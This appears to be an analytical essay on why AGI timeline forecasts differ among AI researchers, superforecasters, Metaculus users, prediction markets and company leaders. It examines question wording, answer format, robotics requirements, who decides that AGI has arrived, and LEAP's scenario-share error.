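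The preprint offers two further explanations, based on interviews in which test respondents talked through the questions. People may have assumed that jobs include physical work and tasks do not, or they may have read FAOL as requiring adoption despite the instruction. The jobs that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated give little support to the first explanation. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39, though AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own field. Respondents who were allowing time for employers to adopt AI should have given later dates for every job, including driving and retail. The dates for those two were early, which suggests that most respondents were thinking about what AI would be able to do.

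Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so the FAOL group might have allowed for wars or other disasters. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years if science continued, while the FAOL group gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years. By a rough calculation from these raw answers, disruption alone could explain the difference only if the chance of a disruption severe enough to stop progress were at least 80%. That is hard to believe, given that the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5%, even though lesser disasters are more likely.

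Carelessness is another possible explanation. Some respondents were certainly careless. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people who gave something a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Most people did take the survey seriously enough to finish, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Random mistakes would scatter the answers in both groups, and would be unlikely to make FAOL decades later in three separate surveys. Careless *reading* is a more serious possibility, because people who skim the definition could take a phrase like "full automation of labor" to mean mass unemployment and answer a question about that instead.

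The two groups also considered slightly different periods. The longest was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency. This difference can't explain the gap, which is just as clear among people who chose their own years.

No single explanation accounts for the 69-year gap, and the survey can't show how much each one contributes. Whether the gap counts as a framing effect depends on whether the questions are equivalent. A commenter on titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which is about a different survey, notes that psychologists seem to reserve the term for cases where the same information is presented in different ways. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the researchers contradicted one another and have no stable collective view of when it will happen. If jobs demand more than tasks, at least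 part of the gap is a definition effect.

AI Impacts randomly divided one population, gave each part a different question, and found a gap between their forecasts more than twice as long as the 32 years between Hassabis and the superforecasters. Because the division was random, one group's inside knowledge or the other's forecasting record can't explain that gap.

The choice of question can reverse a comparison. Compared with the XPT superforecasters' 2060, AI researchers look optimistic if one quotes their date for HLMI and very pessimistic if one quotes their date for FAOL. Writers nearly always quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

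### Asking for a year or for a probability

Whether HLMI and FAOL are equivalent is debatable, but the survey also varied the answer format, which clearly left the event unchanged. Half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Someone with a definite forecast could answer in either format, since both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time.

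In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. Both groups were given the same definition, so the question format alone doubled the forecast time to HLMI.

Grace and colleagues found this effect in every forecasting question of the 2016 survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found it again in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, where people who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who supplied probabilities. At that rate, someone whose probabilities implied a 30-year wait would imply about 13 years if asked to supply years instead. In a statistical model that also included respondents' backgrounds, format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

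Question format also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers for retail salespeople, the median answer among people asked for probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those asked for years instead put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. Researchers don't know which format produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts averages the two.

Company leaders usually forecast by giving a date, as Hassabis does when he says "two to three years". Researchers gave earlier forecasts in this format than when they gave probabilities for set years. On the XPT question about Nick Bostrom, superforecasters gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so format could explain some of the gap between their forecast and Hassabis's. It can't explain the gap between his forecast and the superforecasters' 2060 for advanced AI, because they gave that as a date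 too.

Zhang and colleagues' survey also asked about two thresholds that differ more clearly. Most respondents forecast when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. That is easier to meet than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because it allows machines to fail at some tasks and sets no limit on cost. The 50% date was 2060. Another 49 people, who had also taken part in 2016, answered the original HLMI question, and their 50% date was 2076. The stricter threshold has the later date, as expected, but 49 people are too few to give much weight to the 16-year difference, and they weren't a random part of the 2019 sample.

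If the 16 years are roughly right, a real and fairly large change in what the machines had to do moved people's dates much less than the switch from "tasks" to "occupations" did. The difficulty of a threshold may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their forecasts.

### From researchers to superforecasters

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest edition with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog had posted nothing newer by May 2026. The 2047 forecast is three years old, and researchers surveyed today might well give an earlier date. The effect of wording may be less outdated than the dates, since a 69-year gap remained even after both dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023.

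Superforecasters might react less to such changes. The 2023 respondents spent a median of about 16 minutes on a survey that covered many topics besides timing, and only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive. Many probably made up a date on the spot, so their answers could easily have depended on which examples a word like "occupation" brought to mind. XPT superforecasters had months, could discuss the questions with teammates, and had earned their title partly by reading resolution criteria closely. Someone who sees both definitions is also likely to notice that HLMI implies FAOL, but each AI Impacts respondent saw only one.

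Superforecasters may also be affected by question wording, since practice on short-run questions may not help much with a word like "every" in a question about the 2050s. The survey included no separate group of superforecasters, so it provides no estimate of *S(insider)*, the date superforecasters would give for the insiders' threshold.

The survey isn't much better as evidence about insiders. Industry workers' share of participants was only 61% of their share of non-participants, and "industry" is a broader category than insiders. HLMI and FAOL also both require machines to do everything, and more cheaply than people. None of the company leaders sets both conditions, so the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates can't be used to estimate how far the superforecasters' date would move if they adopted a leader's definition.

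## Whether AGI must be able to do physical work

Superforecasters' late AGI dates are not explained by a requirement for manual work. The questions behind their best-known dates, 2060 in the XPT and 2047 in LEAP, don't include one. Such a requirement should make forecasts later, because robots are well behind software. Much of the confusion comes from Metaculus, which has two AGI questions and includes a robot in only one of them.

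### Metaculus's two questions

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020, and the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), followed in August. People who cite "the Metaculus AGI forecast" usually mean the harder question, as 80,000 Hours does when it gives a median of 2033. Each question lists tests that a single system must pass. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the harder question's criteria in full. The table compares both lists with the XPT's.

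| Test | Metaculus, "weakly general" | Metaculus, "general" | XPT, "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | A two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section; 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns (the Winograd Schema Challenge) | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average | High competency across diverse fields |
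| Programming | None | 90% of interview-level problems right at the first attempt | High competency on interview-level problems |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a model car | None |

The Loebner Silver Prize was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. An adversarial test is harder because the judges try to identify the machine by asking difficult questions. The easier of the two Metaculus questions also uses only tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy, while the tests in the harder one need only be "completable by at least some humans".

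The system has to assemble a one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent model car, by following instructions written for people. Somebody else can supply the arms and hands, since the criteria require only that the system can do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators". It needs to succeed only once, with no time limit, and the robot doesn't have to work in an unfamiliar room, so a system could pass and still be unable to do a plumber's work.

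The requirement that the system be "unified" may matter more than the car. A unified system can, for example, report its progress in words while it builds. A collection of specialised programs wired together doesn't count, but many robots are built in roughly that way. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, mentions that the robot maker Figure has connected its machines to OpenAI's models, which help with understanding a job and tracking a plan. It is debatable whether such a pairing counts as one system.

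The question can also resolve without any car. A confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria would do.

### How the two medians have moved

Hadshar gives the medians for 31 October 2022, the day XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts. Longterm Wiki saved a copy of both questions in March 2026, and the other figures come from Metaculus's pages.

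| Date of forecast | Weakly general | General | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 4 months |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The median date for the harder question was April 2030 in early 2025, moved to 2033 later that year, and then returned to almost where it had been. In the latest figures, Metaculus users give a 25% chance that such a system will exist by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

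The easier question's median has hardly moved in four years, so the gap has narrowed almost entirely because the harder question's median has moved earlier. Metaculus users may now expect capable robots to follow soon after capable software. They may also expect AI to pass the harder question's other tests sooner than they did before. We can't separate these two explanations from the medians alone.

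### How much of the difference is due to robotics

The difference between the medians is a rough upper estimate of the time the robot requirement adds, because some of the difference must come from the harder question's other requirements, which include a tougher Turing test, a broader exam and a set of programming problems.

A third Metaculus question gives some idea of how much the robot requirement matters. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) involves only conversation. In October 2025 its median was May 2029, 19 months later than the median for weakly general AI and about four years earlier than the median for general AI. On these figures, a tougher Turing test could account for 19 months of the 68-month difference. That leaves at most 49 months for the robot, the exam, the programming and the requirement that one system do everything.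 Language models were already good at exams and short programming problems, so the robot probably accounts for most of those 49 months. But only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, against about 1,800 for general AI, and the smaller group may have had different views.

The estimate could also understate the time that robotics adds, because the easier question has some awkward requirements that the harder one lacks. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and it has to learn an Atari game from the screen with standard controls. No developer has much commercial reason to build a system that way, so part of the wait for "weakly general" AI may be for somebody to run an odd set of tests on a suitable system. Any such delay makes the easier question's date later and shrinks the difference between the two dates.

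Three years also can't serve as an upper estimate for *all* physical work, because it applies to one successful assembly of one kit. A threshold that includes the work of nurses, electricians and builders requires machines that work reliably in places nobody has prepared for them, and neither Metaculus question has a requirement like that.

### Which forecasts need a body

Only one of the main forecasting questions has an explicit robot test. Several others implicitly require physical work, because they cover jobs or tasks in general and many jobs are manual. Software alone could not meet a threshold of 90% of all jobs, for example, because far more than a tenth of jobs involve lifting, driving, cleaning, building or caring for people.

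| Question | Does the system have to do physical work? |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, it must assemble a model car |
| AI Impacts, HLMI and FAOL | By implication, since they cover every task and every occupation |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey | By implication, at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Summit on Existential Security poll | By implication, at more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy |
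| XPT, Bostrom affirms AGI | Not stated; Bostrom decides |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No |
| XPT, advanced AI | No |
| Samotsvety, AGI | No |
| LEAP, AGI | No, it covers non-physical tasks only |
| Poll of METR staff | No, it covers remote jobs only |

LEAP explicitly excludes physical work. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI predictions can be scored, reports that the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times what a person would cost. Some forecasts can't go in the table because they don't define AGI. Lee points to the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

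Most company leaders also leave manual work out of their thresholds. Neither side's threshold requires a robot in the comparison between Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 and the superforecasters' forecasts of 2060 or 2047, so physical work contributes nothing to the definition effect. Superforecasters might still picture a robot when they read "AGI", but the XPT's four tests and LEAP's wording give them little reason to.

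Whether AGI must do physical work matters more in comparisons between insiders and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, whose HLMI date of 2047 covers every task, including manual ones. Even there it may matter less than it seems, because the jobs those researchers expected to be automated last were most often in computing and mathematics.

### A mislabelled comparison

A summary table in 80,000 Hours' review of AGI forecasts lists the year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Metaculus users say 2027, with a "four-part definition incl. robotic manipulation". The XPT superforecasters say 2047, and Samotsvety's forecasters say about 2029. 80,000 Hours labels both of these forecasts "Same definition as above".

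Neither group used that definition. The XPT question has an Atari game where Metaculus's harder question has a robotic model-car task. Hadshar describes the XPT criteria as weaker than those of the harder question and stronger than those of Metaculus's easier one. This ranking holds only if the game is easier than the model-car task, which few people would have doubted in 2022.

Samotsvety's definition requires only that a system pass an adversarial Turing test, and doesn't involve a robot either. A system passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. Samotsvety adapted this definition from a Metaculus question, which may be how the mistake arose.

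The superforecasters' 2060 date was for a system that only had to think, talk, write programs and play a video game. 80,000 Hours reasonably calls the Metaculus definition "overly stringent" for including robotics. The mislabelling matters because a reader who thinks the superforecasters faced the same robot test could wrongly conclude that their date is late partly for that reason, and that they would have named an earlier year if the test had left robotics out.

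Correcting the label makes the disagreement larger. In October 2022 the superforecasters gave 2060 for a question that was easier than the one Metaculus users dated to 2040. On the face of it the two groups were 20 years apart. But if the robot and the other differences in wording added *r* years to the Metaculus date, its users would have dated the XPT question to 2040 − *r*, and the same-question gap would be:

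2060 − (2040 − *r*) = 20 + *r* years

Metaculus users gave 2028 for their easier question, which was also easier than the XPT's. If their forecasts were consistent, *r* was between 0 and 12, and the two groups were 20 to 32 years apart on the same question. The difference in wording had made their disagreement look smaller than it was. The same correction applies to the XPT's experts, whose median for advanced AI was 2046. Their forecast looks only six years later than that of Metaculus users, but on the same question it would have been 6 to 18 years later.

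Both forecasts date from the same day, so new information can't explain the gap. But Metaculus users aren't insiders. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people unusually interested in AI, which could easily account for some of the 20 to 32 years. The 80,000 Hours table also compares Metaculus figures from January 2025 with superforecasts from October 2022, which makes the contrast look sharper for a reason unrelated to definitions.

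Samotsvety's forecast also counts against the robotics explanation. Its eight participants met on 21 January 2023 and on average gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They thought the 2030 figure would be roughly a fifth higher if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041, which is the figure Samotsvety reports, and a median of 2038. So within three months of each other, two groups of accomplished forecasters answered questions that didn't require a robot, and their medians were about 20 years apart. Robotics can't explain any of that gap, though the arrival of ChatGPT and other differences between the questions may explain some of it.

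80,000 Hours also complains that the Metaculus definition is too easy. It requires no long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The XPT question has the same weakness, so superforecasters would be unlikely to give an earlier date if they were asked about a threshold like Amodei's "powerful AI" instead.

### How far robots are behind

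AI performs much better on computer tasks than on physical ones, though no single test measures both. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. On OSWorld, a test of AI agents on ordinary computer tasks, the success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Robots do far better in simulation, reaching 89.4% on one set of handling tasks, because real kitchens vary in ways that simulated ones don't.

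Software has also improved faster than most people forecast. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He had been more optimistic than most, but in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he reports that AI had reached 94% by September.

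Progress in physical work has brought no comparable surprise. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all the visible progress is in work that can be done on a computer, and that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that people can try. Outsiders have to rely on demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Some obstacles are mechanical. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and although some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Training data is also a problem, because language models could learn from a large share of all the books ever written and robots have nothing similar.

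The closest evidence on the model car is Rivière and Denain's assessment of furniture assembly, which they put in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage". In the best demonstration they found, a robot at Berkeley positioned wooden planks while a person did all the screwing. The final plank had special handles so that the robot could grip it. Their task is stricter than Metaculus's because the robot can't have trained on that piece of furniture and can take at most four times as long as an average person. For the Metaculus test, a developer could train a robot on the exact Ferrari model for months. But a model car has many small parts, and robots also struggle with precise work on small objects. Robots inserting keys or threading laces were typically three to five times slower than people, and nobody had shown that the skill carried over to new objects.

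Robots already do simple work well in controlled settings. In warehouses, they pick up and move thousands of kinds of items, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability there is above 99%.

Robots have improved since that February 2026 review, but apparently not enough to change its overall assessment. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an October *MIT Technology Review* report, reports that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at others. A newer model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. In January, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had claimed that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year.

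Researchers disagree about whether more training data will solve the problem or robots need a different approach. People who expect a short lag also argue that very capable software could do much of the research that robotics needs. If they are right, manual work might delay even an "any job" threshold by only a few years after the software arrives. If robots need years of new hardware and practice in real homes, the delay could last decades, and an insider and an AI Impacts respondent who agree entirely about software could still give very different dates.

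## Who decides that AGI has arrived

Even with an exact definition of AGI, somebody has to decide whether it has been met. Metaculus relies on a list of tests, while other question writers have relied on one person's verdict, a vote of experts or a company's announcement. Forecasters therefore have to predict that decision as well as the technology's progress. Someone who feels sure that very capable AI will exist by 2030 may still doubt that whoever judges the question will call it AGI by then.

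### Four kinds of judge

| Method | Example | Why a "yes" could come late | Why a "yes" could come early |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests | Metaculus's two AGI questions | One odd test holds up the rest, or nobody runs it | A system passes every test but can't do most jobs |
| One person's verdict | XPT question on Nick Bostrom | The judge has a higher standard, or never comments | The judge is easily impressed |
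| Vote of experts | LEAP's 2026 AGI question | Half the panel remains unconvinced | Voters apply a looser standard than the written one |
| Company announcement | Kalshi's markets, described below | The company avoids the word "AGI" | The company gains by making the claim |

A judge can recognize AGI that exists or announce AGI that doesn't, so the chance of a "yes" by a given date has two parts:

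P(yes) = P(AGI) × P(yes if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(yes if no AGI)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some AI will be able to do almost any remote job by the end of 2030, and would call that AGI. If the forecasting question instead requires an AI to pass a list of tests, a single failure means the answer is "no". A system might manage a law firm's casework but never learn an Atari game under the stated rules, perhaps because its developer sees no reason to try. If the forecaster gives a system that can do almost any remote job a 60% chance of passing every test by the deadline, and a weaker system no chance, their forecast for this question is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

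A named judge may privately hold a standard far above the written one, lose interest in the subject or die. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a capable system will arrive in time, a 50% chance that it would persuade the judge, and an 80% chance that a persuaded judge would say so publicly before the deadline. The probability that the judge declares AGI in time is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32%, although the forecaster still gives a capable system an 80% chance.

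Deciding by vote whether AGI has arrived tends to give a later date because people take time to change their minds. Suppose a system that meets the definition appears in 2029, when 20% of panelists accept that it is AGI, and that share rises by 10 percentage points a year. A majority would form only in 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 AGI question is decided by a majority vote of LEAP's own panelists, so their forecasts are for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it arrives. Insiders would have little influence on such a vote. When the institute introduced the panel, 20 of its 339 experts, about 6%, worked at one of five leading AI companies, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

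A company's announcement is the easiest verdict to check, but it has the loosest connection to what a system can do. Our forecaster gives capable AI an 80% chance. If they think a company with a capable system has a 50% chance of using the word "AGI", and a company without one has a 30% chance, their probability of an announcement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46%. A sceptic who gives capable AI only a 10% chance but shares those two estimates would say 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 32%. Their forecasts of the announcement differ by only 14 points, although they disagree by 70 points about the technology.

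### Betting on an announcement

Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, has run markets on whether a company will announce that it has achieved AGI. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, reproduces the rules for one of them. A company must officially state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, but nobody has to examine the system. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Any public company qualifies, as does any private company if at least two of the listed news organizations have covered its finances or profile.

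The rules also bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, so the people who know most about a company's plans to announce AGI are not supposed to influence the price.

A separate market covers only OpenAI. Its one-sentence rule, given in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, is based on whether OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the only source. The table shows the prices, which are roughly the probabilities traders gave.

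| Announcement comes | Any company (June 2026) | OpenAI (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Not listed | 15% |
| Before 2028 | Not listed | 26% |
| Before 2029 | 64% | Not listed |
| Before 2030 | 71% | 44% |
| Before 2031 | 73% | Not listed |

The prices for an AGI announcement by any company rise very little after 2028. If no company has announced AGI by then, traders give only a 25% chance (9 of the remaining 36 points) that one will do so in the next two years. Few people who expected AI to progress so quickly until 2028 would expect it to stall just afterwards. The pattern makes more sense as a forecast of what companies will say, because a company that still hasn't claimed AGI by 2029 may have decided to avoid the term. Thin trading could also explain it.

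The 71% and 44% prices for announcements before 2030 were recorded two months apart, so the gap between them is hard to interpret exactly. But the wider market should have the higher price, because an ambitious startup with a modest product could settle it by announcing AGI.

Both sets of prices predate the September release of GPT-6 Astra. Under a strict reading of the any-company rules, neither OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" nor Greg Brockman's "I think we're there" clearly states that the company has achieved AGI. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" doesn't specify which company achieved it. A trader who agreed with all three statements could still have bet that the market would stay open. Comparing the 73% with the superforecasters' 2047 therefore doesn't show that traders expect much faster technical progress.

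### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. Each description is several paragraphs long. The table gives some of the main points, and the full text is in Murphy and colleagues.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI handles about half of eight-hour jobs | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
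| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Quick but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | A novel of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

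A capability counts if some AI system has it, is about as reliable as a human professional, and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same time. It counts even if nobody has adopted the system.

LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to choose in December 2030, and to compare the result with the forecasts. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate".

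When the institute released its report in November 2025, it mistakenly presented these shares as probabilities, telling readers that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that best matched the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues used this number as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than company leaders do, so the mistake is directly relevant to the gap between the groups.

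A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A commenter on the institute's announcement compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal worked through how far apart the two numbers could be for LEAP. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" anyway. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then:

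0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

The panel would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of announcing rapid progress, even though the expert thinks the chance of rapid progress is less than one in four. If the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the chance of such an announcement would be about 28%. Panel errors can easily overstate the chance of a rare event, because there are many more cases where the panel could give a false alarm than where it could miss the event.

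That calculation is about the panel's collective choice, whereas LEAP asked for the share of panelists, but the arithmetic is similar. An expert who thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world, and 20% otherwise, expects an average share of 36%. That average is the best answer if the institute penalizes the square of the error, as titotal reports. If it penalized the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier world. Few people would work this out while taking a survey.

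Experts with different assumptions could all predict a share of about 23%, so we can infer little from that figure. Each row below describes one such expert, invented for illustration.

| Belief in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 16% | 90% | 10% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
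| 50% | 40% | 5% | 23% |

The expert in the last row thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, which would put them close to some company leaders, but doubts that colleagues will recognize it.

Many respondents probably never considered any of this and gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel has admitted doing so. If most respondents did the same, the original wording was roughly right by accident. We can't tell, because the survey didn't ask them which question they thought they were answering.

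### The correction and the defence

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The researchers also defended asking about the panel's vote. They said they could check predictions of a vote but could never have scored personal beliefs alone, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the method separates a forecaster's own stubbornness from the likely judgment of the group, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what everyone else will say. He also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and thought the error had little effect on them.

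The scoring argument is a good reason to include the question, but it doesn't explain why LEAP left out the simpler one. The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies such as electricity. It told respondents that nobody would score their answers because the question was inherently subjective, and it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. LEAP could have asked about belief in rapid progress the same way. Titotal suggested asking first for the respondent's own probabilities, then for the chance that the panel would favor each scenario, and then for the share of panelists who would agree if the respondent turned out to be right.

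The institute has since changed the question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a future expert panel. They were instructed to allow for uncertainty about AI and for disagreement among the experts. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, AI experts 16% and superforecasters 13%. But the paper's main text describes these answers as the probability that the world will end up in each scenario, again leaving out the panel.

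These lower figures don't show that experts had become more pessimistic since the summer of 2025. The respondents were a different sample, and they saw the earlier results before answering. The same beliefs can also produce both numbers. Suppose "rapid" has a 15% chance of being the most common choice, and would get 60% of the votes if it is and 16% if it isn't. Its expected share of the votes is then 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 16% ≈ 23%.

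Another problem is that the scenarios combine research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, which may not advance together. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath problems by 2030. AI had passed that level by September 2026, while robots remained far behind. Someone who expects software to surpass Nobel Prize winners by 2028 but robots to remain clumsy might reasonably predict that most panelists will choose "moderate". Murphy and colleagues describe the rapid scenario as the closest of the three to some company leaders' claims, but neither Amodei's nor Hassabis's threshold requires a robot that can fix a sink.

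### Same words, different readings

Even respondents who understood the voting rule could read the same few paragraphs describing a scenario and disagree about what they meant. According to one of the report's authors, some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the percentages, thought the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 was well below 0.1%, and described the scenario as AGI or something close to it.

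Some of the difference is about facts. Bouchard pointed to household robots, which Metaculus users didn't expect in a reliable, general form until 2032. But some of it comes from how people read a description:

- **All or most.** Bouchard asked whether AI would have every capability on the list. LEAP wanted the best overall match, so the slow scenario also covers any world with less progress than it describes.
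- **Quality.** "AI can write a short story" could mean any story at all, or one that people would choose to read.
- **Reliability.** One reader may accept a system that succeeds half the time, while another expects it to fail no more often than a professional does. LEAP specified the stricter standard, but readers can overlook an instruction.
- **Examples or limits.** A system that books vacations and edits papers might be able to do only the things listed, or thousands of similar things as well.

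Careful respondents also misread questions. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, but the institute discarded a question about AI tutoring in schools because so many people had misinterpreted it.

People also disagree about whether existing systems are AGI, and more information about those systems doesn't always settle the question. For decades, many people assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to pass certain tests. When a system passes and still doesn't seem like AGI, they can conclude that AGI has arrived and is less impressive than they imagined. This is roughly the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first language models. They can also conclude that the test was a poor one, which is closer to the view of Hassabis, who keeps pointing to missing abilities. A forecaster who raises the standard after every success will keep placing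 AGI in the future, however fast AI improves.

Similarly, some people forecast the letter of a question and others its spirit. Samotsvety's organisers told their forecasters to follow the spirit, but most surveys give no such instruction. Commentators disagree, for example, about whether Metaculus users are predicting the listed tests or AGI more generally. Literal readers should give later dates than those who follow the spirit if the question requires a Turing test as demanding as Samotsvety's, but earlier dates if it lists easy tests.

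Scoring encourages forecasters to read questions literally. Traders lose money, and tournament forecasters lose points, if they predict the common-sense answer and the question resolves the other way under its written rules. Superforecasters earned their title under rules of this kind. Company leaders usually talk about AGI in interviews, where their forecasts aren't scored, and they have good reason to discuss the general idea rather than a precise definition. If the two groups carry these habits into a shared survey, they could give different dates even if they hold the same beliefs. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

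### Separating reading from belief

Survey researchers have a method for this problem called anchoring vignettes, developed for questions in which people use the same scale differently. Two people may both describe their health as "good" when one can run ten miles and the other can barely climb the stairs. To find out what each person means by "good", researchers ask them to rate the health of several fictional people from short, fixed descriptions. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how each respondent uses the word, and researchers can adjust the answers about respondents' own health accordingly.

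In a version for AGI, respondents would read descriptions of several systems and say whether each one counts as AGI and in what year a system like it will probably exist. The table shows how an invented insider and an invented superforecaster might answer.

| System | Insider: is it AGI? | Insider's date | Superforecaster: is it AGI? | Superforecaster's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Passes exams, but loses track of work that takes more than an hour | No | Exists | No | Exists |
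| B. Finishes week-long projects in most remote jobs, with a person checking the results | Yes | 2028 | No | 2031 |
| C. Holds any remote job for a year without supervision | Yes | 2030 | No | 2037 |
| D. Does everything C does, and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Yes | 2032 | Yes | 2044 |

If asked only when AGI would arrive, the insider would say 2028 and the superforecaster 2044, a gap of 16 years. The insider's threshold for AGI is system B, and their forecasts for that system are only 3 years apart, so the other 13 years come from how they read the word. If we use the superforecaster's threshold, system D, their forecasts are 12 years apart and only 4 years come from how they read the word. As with the definition effect, the split depends on whose threshold one uses, but researchers who had all the answers could report both splits.

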